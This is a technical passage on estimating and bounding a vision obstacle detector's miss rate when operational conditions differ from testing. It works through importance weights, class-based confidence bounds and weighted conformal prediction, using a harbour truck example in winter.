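Suppose the harbour team mixes 3,000 test images, which follow the developers' mix of conditions, with 1,000 winter images. Wet nights appear in 90 of the test images and 150 of the winter ones. The ideal output for a wet-night image is 150/240 = 0.625, so the odds are 1.67. Multiplying by 3,000/1,000 gives a weight of 5, which matches the ratio of the wet-night shares, 15% to 3%. If the team forgot the factor of 3, every weight would be a third of its correct value. Scaling the weights to average one over the test images, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) does, removes that error.

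The ratio may also be easier to learn than the densities. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) notes that two complex densities can have a simple ratio, although it considers the choice between learning the ratio and learning the densities an open question. Harbour scenes differ in many ways, but if only rain and light change in winter, the ratio depends only on rain and light.

This method assumes that every kind of operational scene also occurs in the test set. It also relies on the classifier ignoring differences unrelated to obstacles, but nothing makes it do so. If a camera update changed the image compression between the test campaign and the winter, the classifier could recognise every winter image by its compression. Its output would then be near zero for every test image, and the weights would reflect the update instead of the weather. The team should process both sets identically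 and inspect the images with the most extreme weights.

Other methods fit the ratio without a classifier. KLIEP chooses the weights that bring the reweighted test density as close as possible to the operational one, and LSIF minimises the squared error of the ratio. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) lists further methods that first look for a few dimensions in which the two datasets differ. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) shows that CLIP, a general image-text model, can estimate a related ratio, which is how much more likely an image is alongside a given text than on its own. Using such ratios as training weights improved F1, a combination of precision and recall, by up to 7 points and required only one extra prompt. For the truck, someone would still need to know the profile to write a prompt that describes the winter correctly.

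### Clusters and metadata

A simpler use of embeddings is to group images into conditions. The assessor runs the test and operational images through the same pretrained model, groups similar embeddings with a clustering algorithm, and calculates each cluster's importance weight from the numbers of test and operational images in it.

Clustering the images replaces the density with counts, so the methods for stating uncertainty about a list of conditions apply again. As with any condition, the images in one cluster should be about equally hard for the detector, but nothing ensures that a general vision model will group them that way. The number of clusters must also be chosen. With 500 clusters, one might hold 4% of the winter images and 0.1% of the test images. Its weight would be 40, but a test set of 3,000 would have only three images in that cluster.

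Metadata such as the time, weather, location and state of the floodlights can define operating conditions without an image model. A person can understand these conditions and check them against other records. However, the metadata may be wrong or badly synchronised, and a weather station on the quay doesn't measure the state of the truck's lens. It is sensible to use metadata to define the main conditions and images to look for differences within each one. For example, the harbour team could train a classifier to tell the wet-night test images from the wet-night winter images. If it succeeds and the cause isn't a camera setting, the two sets differ in some way that the label "wet night" doesn't capture, perhaps sleet instead of drizzle.

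### Checking an estimated profile

The simplest check compares the estimate with operational data that was not used to make it. The harbour team should hold out whole shifts, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies in both the estimation and held-out data. It can then compare the predicted frequency of each cluster or region with the count in the held-out shifts. A single statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution is less useful. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that such tests can lose power in high dimensions, so a pass may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

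The team can also check a ratio classifier directly. After reweighting, the test images should resemble the held-out operational images in properties that can be measured independently, such as the share of wet nights recorded by the weather station. If the weighted share is 9% and the station recorded 15%, the weights are wrong.

*Calibration* means that the classifier's outputs match observed frequencies, so about 60% of held-out images with an output near 0.6 really come from the log. Small errors matter because the formula uses odds. If the output for wet nights is 0.75 instead of 0.625, the weight becomes 9 instead of 5, and the truck's estimated winter miss rate rises from 0.48% to 0.64% after rescaling the weights. An output of 0.5 would lower the estimate to 0.38%. The effect is much larger near 1, where going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the weight by about five. Good calibration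 isn't enough, though. A classifier that outputs 0.25 for every image in the harbour's mixture is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every image a weight of 1.

Training several classifiers from different random starting points shows whether the weights are stable. The team can also test the whole procedure on a known shift by drawing a mock winter set from the test images in proportions of 40/20/25/15 and checking that the procedure recovers a weight of about 5 for wet nights. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) similarly tests its estimator on simulated data with known densities, including high-dimensional data whose real variation has only two dimensions.

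Elaborate checks can also fail. Earlier work had used annealed importance sampling to verify estimated log densities, but *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) found it highly unstable for one family of methods, with results that varied greatly with the user's choice of step size.

The profile matters only through the failure rate it produces, so the team should repeat the calculation with different embeddings, latent dimensions, bandwidths and numbers of clusters, and report the range. If three reasonable embeddings give winter miss rates of 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.9%, the choice of embedding probably contributes more uncertainty than the size of the log. Agreement between embeddings is limited evidence that the estimate is accurate, because they may all discard the same information.

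Regions without data need separate treatment. A kernel density estimate whose kernels have infinite support is positive everywhere, so it assigns a frequency to scenes that nobody has logged, and that frequency depends mostly on the bandwidth. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments*, some empty cells are likely to fill up as the system operates, but most to stay empty because they correspond to no physically plausible image. Before operation, an assessor can't easily tell which are which. If a log of 1,000 independent encounters contains no snow, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that snow makes up less than about 0.3% of encounters in the logged period.

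Scenes that occur in the log but not in the test set have no results to reweight. Suppose they make up 2% of winter encounters. Without other evidence, the detector could miss all of them, which would raise the miss rate from about 0.5% to about 2.5%. The team should report this share next to the estimate, since the weighted average leaves it out.

### When the embedding discards the cause of failure

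Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each group of inputs is the same in testing and in operation, and an embedding that drops a feature the detector is sensitive to can break this assumption. For the truck, the loss can be calculated from the miss rates and mixes already given:

| What the embedding keeps | Estimated winter miss rate |
|---|---|
| Neither light nor rain | 0.21% |
| Rain only | 0.27% |
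| Light only | 0.36% |
| Light and rain | 0.48% |

If the embedding keeps only the lighting, for example, the calculation assigns all encounters at night a miss rate of 0.72%, the average over the test nights. Most test nights were dry, but nearly two in five of the winter's night encounters are wet. The checks on the ratio classifier might not reveal this mismatch, because the weights are correct within that embedding.

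This is a realistic risk because an embedding that suits one purpose may not suit another. Ding and colleagues argue that densities of raw pixels fail because they group images by colour, brightness and texture, while embeddings help because they group images by content. But rain and darkness change brightness and texture. The autoencoder for the underwater images kept the essential features of the objects and blurred the background, which is harmless unless the detector fails because of something in the background, such as a reflection on wet ground.

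The detector's internal features determine its output, so they can share its blind spots. If the detector misses a black container, its features for that scene may look just like those for an empty road. Features from a different model, combined with metadata, are less likely to have the same blind spots.

The best check is to train a simple model to predict from the embedding whether the detector missed an obstacle, and then look for conditions in which the detector misses obstacles more often than the model predicts. This requires failures to examine, so a campaign with 1,000 encounters from each condition works much better than one that uses the developers' mix of conditions.

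## Bounding the failure rate when the test mix differs from operational use

Importance weights don't help after a run without failures, because the weighted miss rate is then zero under every profile. The assessor needs an upper bound instead, and the bound ln(1/α)/N holds only when the tests have the same mix of demands as operation. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound for differing mixes that requires only the number of tests in each class of demand and the frequency of each class in operation.

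Suppose the harbour developers release a later version of the obstacle detector, and it has no misses in 3,000 independent tests, of which 2,100 are on dry days, 450 on wet days, 360 on dry nights and 90 on wet nights. For this mix, which is the developers' usual one, the simple bound is 0.10% at 95% confidence. But the harbour needs the bound for its winter mix.

### Which failure rates a clean run leaves possible

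Let q_i be the unknown miss rate in condition i, n_i the number of tests there and p_i its share of encounters in operation. The chance that every test succeeds is

Π (1 − q_i)^(n_i)

As with the simple bound, the assessor rejects any combination of miss rates that would have produced a clean run with probability below α. The overall miss rate in operation is Σ p_i·q_i, and its upper bound is its largest value among the remaining combinations.

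A simpler method is to calculate a separate 95% bound for each condition and take the weighted sum. For the developers' own mix this gives 0.40%, four times the simple bound from the same tests. The sum is too high because it assumes that the detector had unusually few test failures by chance in all four conditions at once. With a 5% chance in each, that would happen about six times in a million.

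The exact maximum has no simple formula, since with m classes there are 2^m − 1 candidate solutions to check. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace (1 − q_i)^(n_i) with exp(−q_i·n_i), which is never smaller. This makes a clean run look slightly more likely than it is, so the assessor rejects fewer combinations and the bound can only go up. Taking logarithms turns the condition for keeping a combination into

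Σ n_i·q_i ≤ ln(1/α)

The term n_i·q_i is the expected number of misses in the tests of condition i. At 95% confidence the right-hand side is about 3.0, so the remaining combinations are those with at most about three expected misses in the whole campaign.

### Why the worst case puts all the doubt in one condition

The assessor finds the bound by assigning those three expected misses to where they would most increase the overall miss rate in operation. One expected miss in the tests of condition i corresponds to a miss rate of 1/n_i there, which adds p_i/n_i to the overall rate.

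| Condition | Failure-free tests | Winter share | Added to the winter rate per expected miss | Winter rate if all the doubt is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2,100 | 40% | 0.019% | 0.06% |
| Day, wet | 450 | 20% | 0.044% | 0.13% |
| Night, dry | 360 | 25% | 0.069% | 0.21% |
| Night, wet | 90 | 15% | 0.167% | 0.50% |

Moving any of the doubt from wet nights to another condition lowers the total, so the worst case leaves it all on wet nights. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the procedure as filling bins. Each class is a bin that holds at most p_i, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%, and the assessor fills the bin with the smallest n_i/p_i first. If the budget runs out before that bin is full, the bound is

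max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α)

For the winter harbour, the bound is 0.50%. It corresponds to a detector that misses 3.3% of obstacles on wet nights and none in any other condition. Such a detector would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. The developers may have good reasons to think their detector doesn't behave this way, but those reasons are prior knowledge, which the bound doesn't use.

The winter bound is five times the bound for the test mix. At any confidence level, this factor is the largest importance weight, which is the largest ratio of a class's frequency in operation to its frequency in the tests. The original detector's true miss rate rose only by a factor of 2.3 in winter, because some of its misses came from classes with weights below five. The bound has to use the largest weight because a test run without failures doesn't show which class has the highest failure rate.

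In effect, only 600 of the 3,000 tests are relevant to the winter. These are all 90 wet-night tests and as many of the others as fit the winter mix: 240 on dry days, 120 on wet days and 150 on dry nights. Miller and colleagues suggested in 1992 that testers discard results that don't fit a new profile, and the derivation formally justifies doing so for confidence bounds.

### How much a rare class can cost

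Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, with 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests. If the operational profile matches the test mix, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. They then raise the frequency of the class with six tests from 0.2% to 10.2% and lower that of the largest class from 50% to 40%. The formula now gives a bound of 5.1%, and the exact numerical solution is 4.0%.

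The difference between the two comes from replacing (1 − q)^n with an exponential, which is accurate only for small q. Six clean tests leave a failure rate of up to 39% possible in that class, but the exponential version allows 50%. The overstatement depends on the number of tests in the worst class:

| Tests in the worst class | Most by which the formula overstates the 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 6 | 27% |
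| 30 | 5% |
| 90 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.5% |

For the harbour's 90 wet-night tests, the exact bound is therefore between 0.49% and 0.50%. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020), Bishop and Povyakalo later used the same argument for systems whose components are tested separately. They put the error at no more than 1% for campaigns of over a thousand tests.

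The formula breaks down if the worst class has fewer than ln(1/α) tests, which means fewer than three at 95% confidence or five at 99%. With a single wet-night test, it would give a bound of 45%, although wet nights make up only 15% of winter encounters. The assessor then has to assume that the detector fails in every wet-night encounter, which contributes 15%, and assign the rest of the budget to dry nights, which brings the bound to about 15.1%. A class without any tests always contributes its full frequency to the bound. The September log's interval for the frequency of fog in the harbour extends to 2.7% of encounters, so if the detector has never been tested in fog, no number of failure-free tests in clear weather can bring the bound below 2.7%.

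In 2013 Ehrenberger proposed the bound ln(1/α)·Σ p_i²/n_i, which can be too low because it averages the ratios p_i/n_i instead of taking the largest. For the five-class example it gives about 0.6%, far below the exact 4.0%. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.21% because they left out the factor ln 20.) For the winter harbour it gives 0.18%, yet a detector with a winter miss rate of almost 0.5% could have passed the tests.

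### Extra tests as insurance

To keep the original bound under a new profile, each class needs at least p_i·N tests, where N is the original total. The winter mix therefore needs 1,200 tests on dry days, 600 on wet days, 750 on dry nights and 450 on wet nights. The harbour team already has more than enough on dry days, so it needs 150 more on wet days, 390 on dry nights and 360 on wet nights. If the detector passes all 900 of these tests, the bound returns to 0.10%. If the team can run only the 360 wet-night tests, dry nights become the worst case and the bound is 0.21%.

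The team can also add tests to guard against a change in profile before it knows the new one. If a class might be more frequent than expected by up to Δp, then N·Δp extra tests in that class keep the higher frequency from raising the bound. These tests don't improve the bound for the expected profile, so they help only if the class turns out to be more frequent. Based on the September log, the wet-night share could be as high as 7.0%, which calls for 210 wet-night tests instead of 90.

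In the five-class example, adding 300 tests to the smallest class lowers the worst-case bound from 5.1% to 0.23%. The bound stays above 0.1% because the frequency of another class might rise instead. The worst case is now an increase in the share of the class with 234 tests, from 7.8% to 17.8%. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.1% as long as no class's frequency rises by more than 10 percentage points.

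Guarding against underestimated frequencies of rare classes takes few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving each of 50 very infrequent classes at least five tests adds at most 250 to the 4,600 needed for a pfd of 0.1% at 99% confidence. But five tests out of 4,600 protect the bound only while the class stays below about 0.11% of demands. Without the extra tests, the bound could rise a hundredfold if a class with an expected frequency of one in a million might occur once in 10,000 demands.

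If the assessor knows only that no class will exceed some frequency p_max, every class needs

n_i = (p_max/q_target) · ln(1/α)

tests to support the target. For a target of 0.1% at 95% confidence and a cap of 40% on each condition, the harbour team needs 1,199 tests per condition, or about 4,800 in total. The result would hold for the winter mix, the developers' mix with its dry-day share cut to 40%, and anything else under the cap. With no cap at all, the team needs about 3,000 tests per condition, and the bound then holds even in a harbour where every encounter happens on a wet night.

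### When the tests did produce failures

The bound requires a run without failures, but the developers of an image detector usually expect some misses and want an estimate that includes them. They can reweight the results by class, which statisticians call *stratified estimation*. If f_i of the n_i tests in class i failed, the estimate is

Σ p_i·f_i/n_i

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that the corresponding estimate of a classifier's accuracy is correct on average if testers draw inputs at random within each class. The estimate's variance is the sum of the class variances, each multiplied by the square of the class's weight.

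Suppose the original harbour detector missed obstacles in 2 of 2,100 tests, 1 of 450, 1 of 360 and 2 of 90. The winter estimate is 0.49%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, almost all of it from wet nights. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from just below zero to 0.97%. A miss rate cannot be negative, which suggests that the normal approximation does not work with so few failures.

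A better interval combines the Wilson intervals for each class, which stay between 0% and 100% even when failures are rare. *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (2021) combines such intervals to compare two groups in medical-style studies, and the same method works for one weighted rate. To find the distance from the overall estimate to its upper limit, the assessor multiplies the distance from each class's estimate to its upper Wilson limit by the class's weight, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The lower limit works the same way. For the harbour, the interval is 0.23% to 1.40%, so the normal approximation understated the upper limit by almost a third.

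Using the raw number of tests as n can understate the uncertainty of a reweighted estimate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends sorting existing test cases into classes and reweighting them, and also gives a simple interval of p̂ ± z·√(p̂/n) for randomly chosen tests. By that formula, estimating a miss rate of 0.48% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 18,400 tests from the winter mix. If the harbour team applied the formula to the reweighted estimate with n = 3,000, it would report a margin of 0.25 percentage points, about half the 0.49 points given by the stratified variance.

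Testers who expect failures can choose the allocation of tests that gives the smallest variance. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, show why proportional allocation may be poor. Suppose 1% of demands come from a class in which the software fails 10% of the time, and it never fails elsewhere. Allocating 1,000 tests proportionally puts ten in that class, with a 35% chance that none of them fails. Putting 100 tests there would produce about ten failures.

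The standard rule makes the number of tests in each class proportional to the class's frequency times the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(q_i(1 − q_i)). The guidelines mistakenly say "variance" here. For the harbour's winter estimate, the standard rule puts about 1,080 of 3,000 tests on wet nights and cuts the standard error from 0.24 to 0.11 points.

The rule is hard to apply because it needs the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a wrong guess about which classes are weak can do more harm than good. They add that when developers expect no failures, it may be best not to bias the profile.

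A neural network's confidence in each answer is the obvious guide to which inputs it will get wrong. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) grouped inputs by confidence and found that the advantage dropped drastically when the model fitted the operational data badly, and a bad fit is the usual reason for testing on operational data. The paper instead used the behaviour of the network's neurons.

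### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

Another way to carry a bound to a new profile comes from work on conventional software. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) starts from the idea that testing tends to remove faults that cause frequent failures, while faults that cause rare failures add little to the overall failure rate. The worst case is a fault with an intermediate failure rate, so after T tests a single fault contributes at most 1/(e·T) to the chance of failure on the next test. With N faults, the bound is N/(e·T).

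When the profile changes, some parts of the code run more often. Bishop assumes that each fault sits in one segment of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. The failure-rate bound then scales by the average ratio of new to old execution rates, weighted by the length of each segment. In a program with two equally long branches, if the tests use both equally, the scale factor is 1 however use changes later. If 99% of the tests go down one branch and operational use is split evenly between the two, the factor is 17.

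Bishop calculated these factors for a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, using three distributions of random inputs. Testing mostly with central values and operating mostly with extreme ones multiplied the bound by 346, because the tests had rarely reached the code that handles extremes. When the tests were spread evenly over the input range, the largest factor was 1.21. He also simulated a change of profile using the measured failure rates of 12 known faults in the program, and the resulting rates stayed below the rescaled bounds.

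A neural network runs the same code on every image, so execution rates are the same in summer and winter, and the scale factor is always one. The method would therefore predict no change for the original harbour detector, although its miss rate more than doubles. The version of Bishop and Povyakalo's formula that counts executions of code segments instead of demands has the same problem. Bishop acknowledged that a fault can cause more failures without its code running more often, if the inputs that trigger it become more common. In a network, this is the main way a new profile changes the failure rate. Code coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that scales images or merges overlapping detections.

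### When the failure rate within a condition changes

All these calculations, like any reweighting, assume that the failure rate within each class is the same in operation as in testing. Littlewood and Strigini make this an explicit condition for calculating reliability in a new environment without new tests.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, give an example of how a bound on the failure rate can fail when the test mix differs from operational use. In tests for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, they drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. With 20 lux of street lighting and the mannequin in black, the Mazda slowed by 84% on average. With reflective strips added at the joints, it didn't slow down at all.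 The Honda slowed for black clothing under street lights but never when the mannequin wore the strips, while the Subaru stopped in every trial but one.

The study is small, with three cars and at most three trials per combination, and it tested whole braking systems, not just their detectors. The strips were on black clothing, whereas work clothing usually has them on fluorescent material, which may be easier to recognise. But AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports similarly varied results, from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, in tests with the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance workers.

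If clothing matters this much, "night, dry" is too coarse a class. Dock workers often wear reflective clothing. If people in such clothing make up 5% of the truck's winter encounters and the developers never tested with any, the bound can't be lower than 5%, but the four-condition calculation would still give 0.50%. The unlit yard has the same effect on a smaller scale. It accounts for 30 of the 90 wet-night tests but half of the winter's wet-night encounters, so treating it as its own class raises the bound to 0.75%.

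One safeguard is to keep checking the failure rate for each class after deployment. *CUBICS* (2026) attaches a separate reliability claim to each situation a perception component may meet and compares it with the successes and failures that follow. Its evaluation simulates 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, so the correct answer was available for every cycle, whereas a real harbour truck has no record of the obstacles it missed.

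Another safeguard is to divide the conditions further, but this raises the bound if any new class has too few tests. Suppose the team draws 3,000 tests at random from the true winter mix, and the detector passes them all. The simple bound, which needs no classes, is 0.10%. If the team then sorts the same tests into 1,000 equally frequent classes, about 50 classes will have no tests by chance. Those classes make up 5% of encounters, so the class-by-class bound is more than 5%.

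## Bounding the failure rate without dividing inputs into classes

When a classifier learns importance weights from images, each image gets its own weight, and the assessor may have no list of conditions for grouping the tests. The weights are enough to estimate the operational failure rate without one. If the assessor knows only how far the operational profile is from the test profile, they can still compute a worst-case bound, but most such bounds are far too loose for rare failures.

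### What a weighted sample is worth

Let f_i be 1 if the component failed test i and 0 if it passed, and let w_i be the weight of that test. The weighted estimate of the operational failure rate is

Σ w_i·f_i / Σ w_i

The weights only have to be correct up to a constant factor because the formula divides by their sum. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that this division introduces a bias but can reduce the variance.

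Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, because a few tests then count for most of the total. The *chi-square divergence* χ² measures the unevenness as the average of (w − 1)² over the test profile. For the harbour truck's winter it is 0.77, and wet nights account for 0.48 of that. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) defines the *effective sample size* as

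n / (1 + χ²)

By this measure, the developers' 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,700 tests drawn from the winter mix. An assessor without a formula for the profile can calculate (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² from the recorded weights, which gives nearly the same number in a large sample. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) treats a low value as a warning that more samples may be needed.

A high effective sample size is less informative, because it depends only on the weights and does not account for where the failures occur. The weighted estimate of the truck's winter miss rate has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, about what 800 tests drawn directly from the winter mix would give. This is fewer than the effective sample size of 1,700 because most winter misses happen on wet nights, where each observed miss counts five times.

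A gap in the tests may also not show up in the recorded weights. If the developers had never tested on wet nights, the weights for the other three conditions would be fairly even, and the effective sample size would rise to about 2,200.

High-dimensional inputs make the problem much worse. If several independent features shift at once, their weights multiply, and so do their values of 1 + χ². If ten independent features each shifted as much as the harbour's conditions do, 3,000 tests would have an effective sample size of about ten.

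### Three worst-case bounds

Suppose the assessor knows the failure rate p under the test profile and one measure of the size of the shift. That measure can be the largest weight W, the chi-square divergence, or the total variation distance (TV).

The operational failure rate is the average of w·f over the test profile. The largest weight is W, so the rate is at most W·p. For the truck, this bound is 5 × 0.208%, or about 1.0%.

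**Chi-square.** The difference between the operational and test failure rates equals the average of (w − 1)(f − p) over the test profile, which is the covariance of the weights and the failures. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the operational rate is at most

p + √(χ² · p(1 − p))

For the truck this is 4.2%.

No group of inputs can change in probability by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new input distributions. The failing inputs are one such group, so the failure rate after the shift is at most p + TV, or 30.2% for the truck.

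All three are correct, since the true winter rate is 0.48%, but they behave very differently as the detector improves:

| Miss rate under the test mix | Largest weight | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.208% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 30.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.89% | 30.0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.088% | 30.0% |

A distance measures how much the profile has changed, but not which inputs became more common. The bound must therefore allow for the whole change favouring inputs on which the detector fails. In the chi-square worst case, missed obstacles become 20 times as common, and in the total variation worst case, 30% of encounters turn into misses. The real winter makes missed obstacles 2.3 times as common.

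Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how much the probability p of a rare event changes when a model's parameters change. They show that the standard variance-based bound on the relative change grows as 1/√p, and they call it "rather useless" for this purpose. The chi-square bound has the same weakness.

Their alternative uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures that differ in how much they emphasise extreme weights. A simple bound of this kind is (average of w^a)^(1/a) · p^(1 − 1/a), where a larger a gives extreme weights more influence. For the truck, the bound is 2.1% at a = 4 and 1.4% at a = 10, and it approaches the largest-weight bound as a grows.

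Supporting a claim of 0.1% for the winter with the chi-square bound would require a miss rate of about one in 770,000 under the test mix, which takes about 2.3 million failure-free tests to demonstrate at 95% confidence. With the largest-weight bound, a miss rate of 0.02% under the test mix is enough, which takes about 15,000 failure-free tests. The total variation bound can't support the claim with any amount of testing. An assessor who wants to claim a failure rate near one in a thousand therefore needs a limit on the weights themselves, not just a small average distance.

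The assessor doesn't know p exactly and has to use an upper confidence limit. With no misses in 3,000 tests, the 95% limit is 0.10%. The largest weight then gives a winter bound of 0.50%, the same as the class-by-class bound, and chi-square gives 2.9%. If the original detector missed six obstacles in 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.39% and the largest-weight bound rises to 2.0%.

### Choosing how far the profile may move

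A *distributionally robust* bound is the worst average risk over all distributions within a stated distance of the test data. For a component that either fails or doesn't, the three bounds above are exactly these worst cases. The general version also covers failures of different severity, such as a missed person and a missed crate. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) defines the general version for any bounded risk, and limits the shift by bounding either the weights or an *f-divergence*, one of a family of distances that includes chi-square.

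The assessor has to choose a type of distance and its size, called the radius. *Robust Validation* (2020), which uses f-divergences to make prediction sets robust, describes this choice as a longstanding problem. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses the choice of radius for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The error due to the shift disappears once the radius is at least the distance to the operational distribution, but a larger radius makes the result more conservative. Choosing the radius well therefore requires knowing that distance, which is hard to learn without operational data.

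A bound computed from the wrong period's data can be too low. In the harbour's September log, the largest weight is only 1.2, on wet days, so the bound is 0.25%, about half the true winter rate. The chi-square bound for September is 0.73%, which exceeds the winter rate only because the bound is loose. By chi-square, the winter mix is about sixty times farther from the test mix than the September mix is.

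When no operational data exist, the team can calculate the largest shift under which its claim still holds. The claim that the original detector misses at most 1% of obstacles holds as long as no kind of encounter becomes more than 4.8 times as common as it was in testing. The harbour's staff can judge whether conditions will stay within that limit, and here they should object, because wet nights become five times as common in winter. Any claim that conditions stay within the limit remains an assumption until someone checks it against a log.

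Estimating the worst-case risk from a sample is also harder than estimating an average. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that the estimate can converge slowly, because the worst-case risk may depend on events too rare to appear in the sample. It depends more on such events when the radius is large.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

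*Conformal prediction* adjusts a component's output so that the component fails no more often than a chosen rate α, rather than estimating how often it fails. The output is usually a set of possible answers, and *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the correct one.

Suppose the truck's detector gives each scene a score that is higher the less the scene looks like an obstacle, and the truck brakes whenever the score is at or below a threshold. The team runs the detector on new encounters with real obstacles, called the calibration set, and sets the threshold just high enough to catch a share 1 − α of them, with a small correction for the next encounter. If the calibration encounters and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance of missing the next obstacle is at most α. A higher threshold also makes the truck brake more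 often when there is no obstacle.

Winter breaks exchangeability. Ignoring the shift reduces coverage by at most the total variation distance, as Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, point out, but for the truck that would allow a loss of 30 percentage points. In 2019 Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting the calibration scores. Each calibration encounter gets a share of the total in proportion to its weight, and the new encounter x gets the share

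w(x) / (w(x) + Σ w_i)

with an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to 1 − α. If the new encounter's own share exceeds α, no finite threshold is high enough.

This matters when α is small. With 3,000 calibration encounters from the developers' mix, a wet-night encounter gets a share of 5/3,005, or 0.17%. If the target miss rate is 0.1%, that share exceeds it, so the truck would have to brake at every wet-night scene, whatever the detector's score. Avoiding this would take at least about 5,000 calibration encounters.

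The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) tested standard weighted conformal prediction on four public datasets with artificial covariate shifts and known weights. Coverage fell below the 90% target for 47% to 53% of the calibration sets.

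A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is stronger, because it limits the failure rate to α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. Park and colleagues' method keeps each calibration encounter with probability w/W, so that the kept encounters follow the operational profile, and then applies an exact binomial bound. For the truck, it keeps about 600 of 3,000 encounters. At that rate, a 0.1% target at 95% confidence needs about 15,000 calibration encounters. Because the selection is random, two analysts with the same data can get different thresholds.

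Pournaderi instead keeps all the encounters and raises the coverage target by a calculated margin. The margin depends mainly on the average weight in the share α of operation where the weights are largest. In his example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of operation, so its weight is 21, but the average over the 5% of operation with the largest weights is only 5.2. This averaging doesn't help with the truck, because wet nights make up 15% of the winter and the average weight over any smaller share is still 5. With his basic margin, getting a finite threshold for the 0.1% target takes about 30,000 encounters.

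Conformal methods can also limit an average loss instead of a miss rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends this to shifted data by weighting the losses, provided the weights are bounded.

### When the weights are estimates

The guarantees so far assume exact weights. Lei and Candès showed in 2021 that using estimated weights reduces average coverage by at most half the average absolute error of the weights over the test profile. If the harbour's classifier gives wet nights a weight of 3 instead of 5, coverage could fall by up to 5.4 percentage points after the weights are rescaled. That may be tolerable for a target of 80% coverage, but it would reduce a guarantee of 99.9% to 94.5%.

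The loss is often smaller, because only errors related to the score affect coverage. In Pournaderi's simulations, the effect on coverage was 4 to 28 times smaller than the total variation distance between the true and estimated profiles when the weights came from a correctly specified logistic regression. A kernel estimate in five dimensions also had little effect on coverage, but its largest weight was 36 when the largest true weight was 4.1, so the PAC margin became too large to give a finite threshold. The assessor can't measure the effect on coverage from the calibration data and the estimated weights alone.

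Wang and Goel limit the damage from extreme weights by capping them while learning the ratio. They estimate what share of the operational profile the cap removes and raise the coverage target by about that amount. A cap of 3 on the truck's weights removes 6% of the winter profile, so the team would have to raise a 99.9% target by about six points, which would put it above 100%. Capping helps only if the share of the profile it removes is smaller than the failure rate the assessor can accept.

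### Coverage under real shifts

Wang and Goel tested their method on photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating on some locations and testing on others. The model chose among 182 species, and the coverage target was 80%. Unweighted conformal prediction had average coverage significantly below the target. The weighted methods came close to 80% on average, and the capped version varied least over 30 trials. But with the cap raised to 40 or 80, coverage fell well below the target.

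In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) learn a threshold that varies with the input, without estimating the full likelihood ratio. They report that their method outperforms existing ones on RxRx1, an image dataset with covariate shift. Their coverage guarantee allows a small error, which would have to be well below 0.1 percentage points to support a claim of a 0.1% failure rate.

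Results are much worse when operating conditions go beyond those tested. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 prediction-interval methods, with a target of 95% coverage, on seven engineering datasets. When the test data resembled the calibration data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data or an air-quality sensor moving from autumn into winter, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

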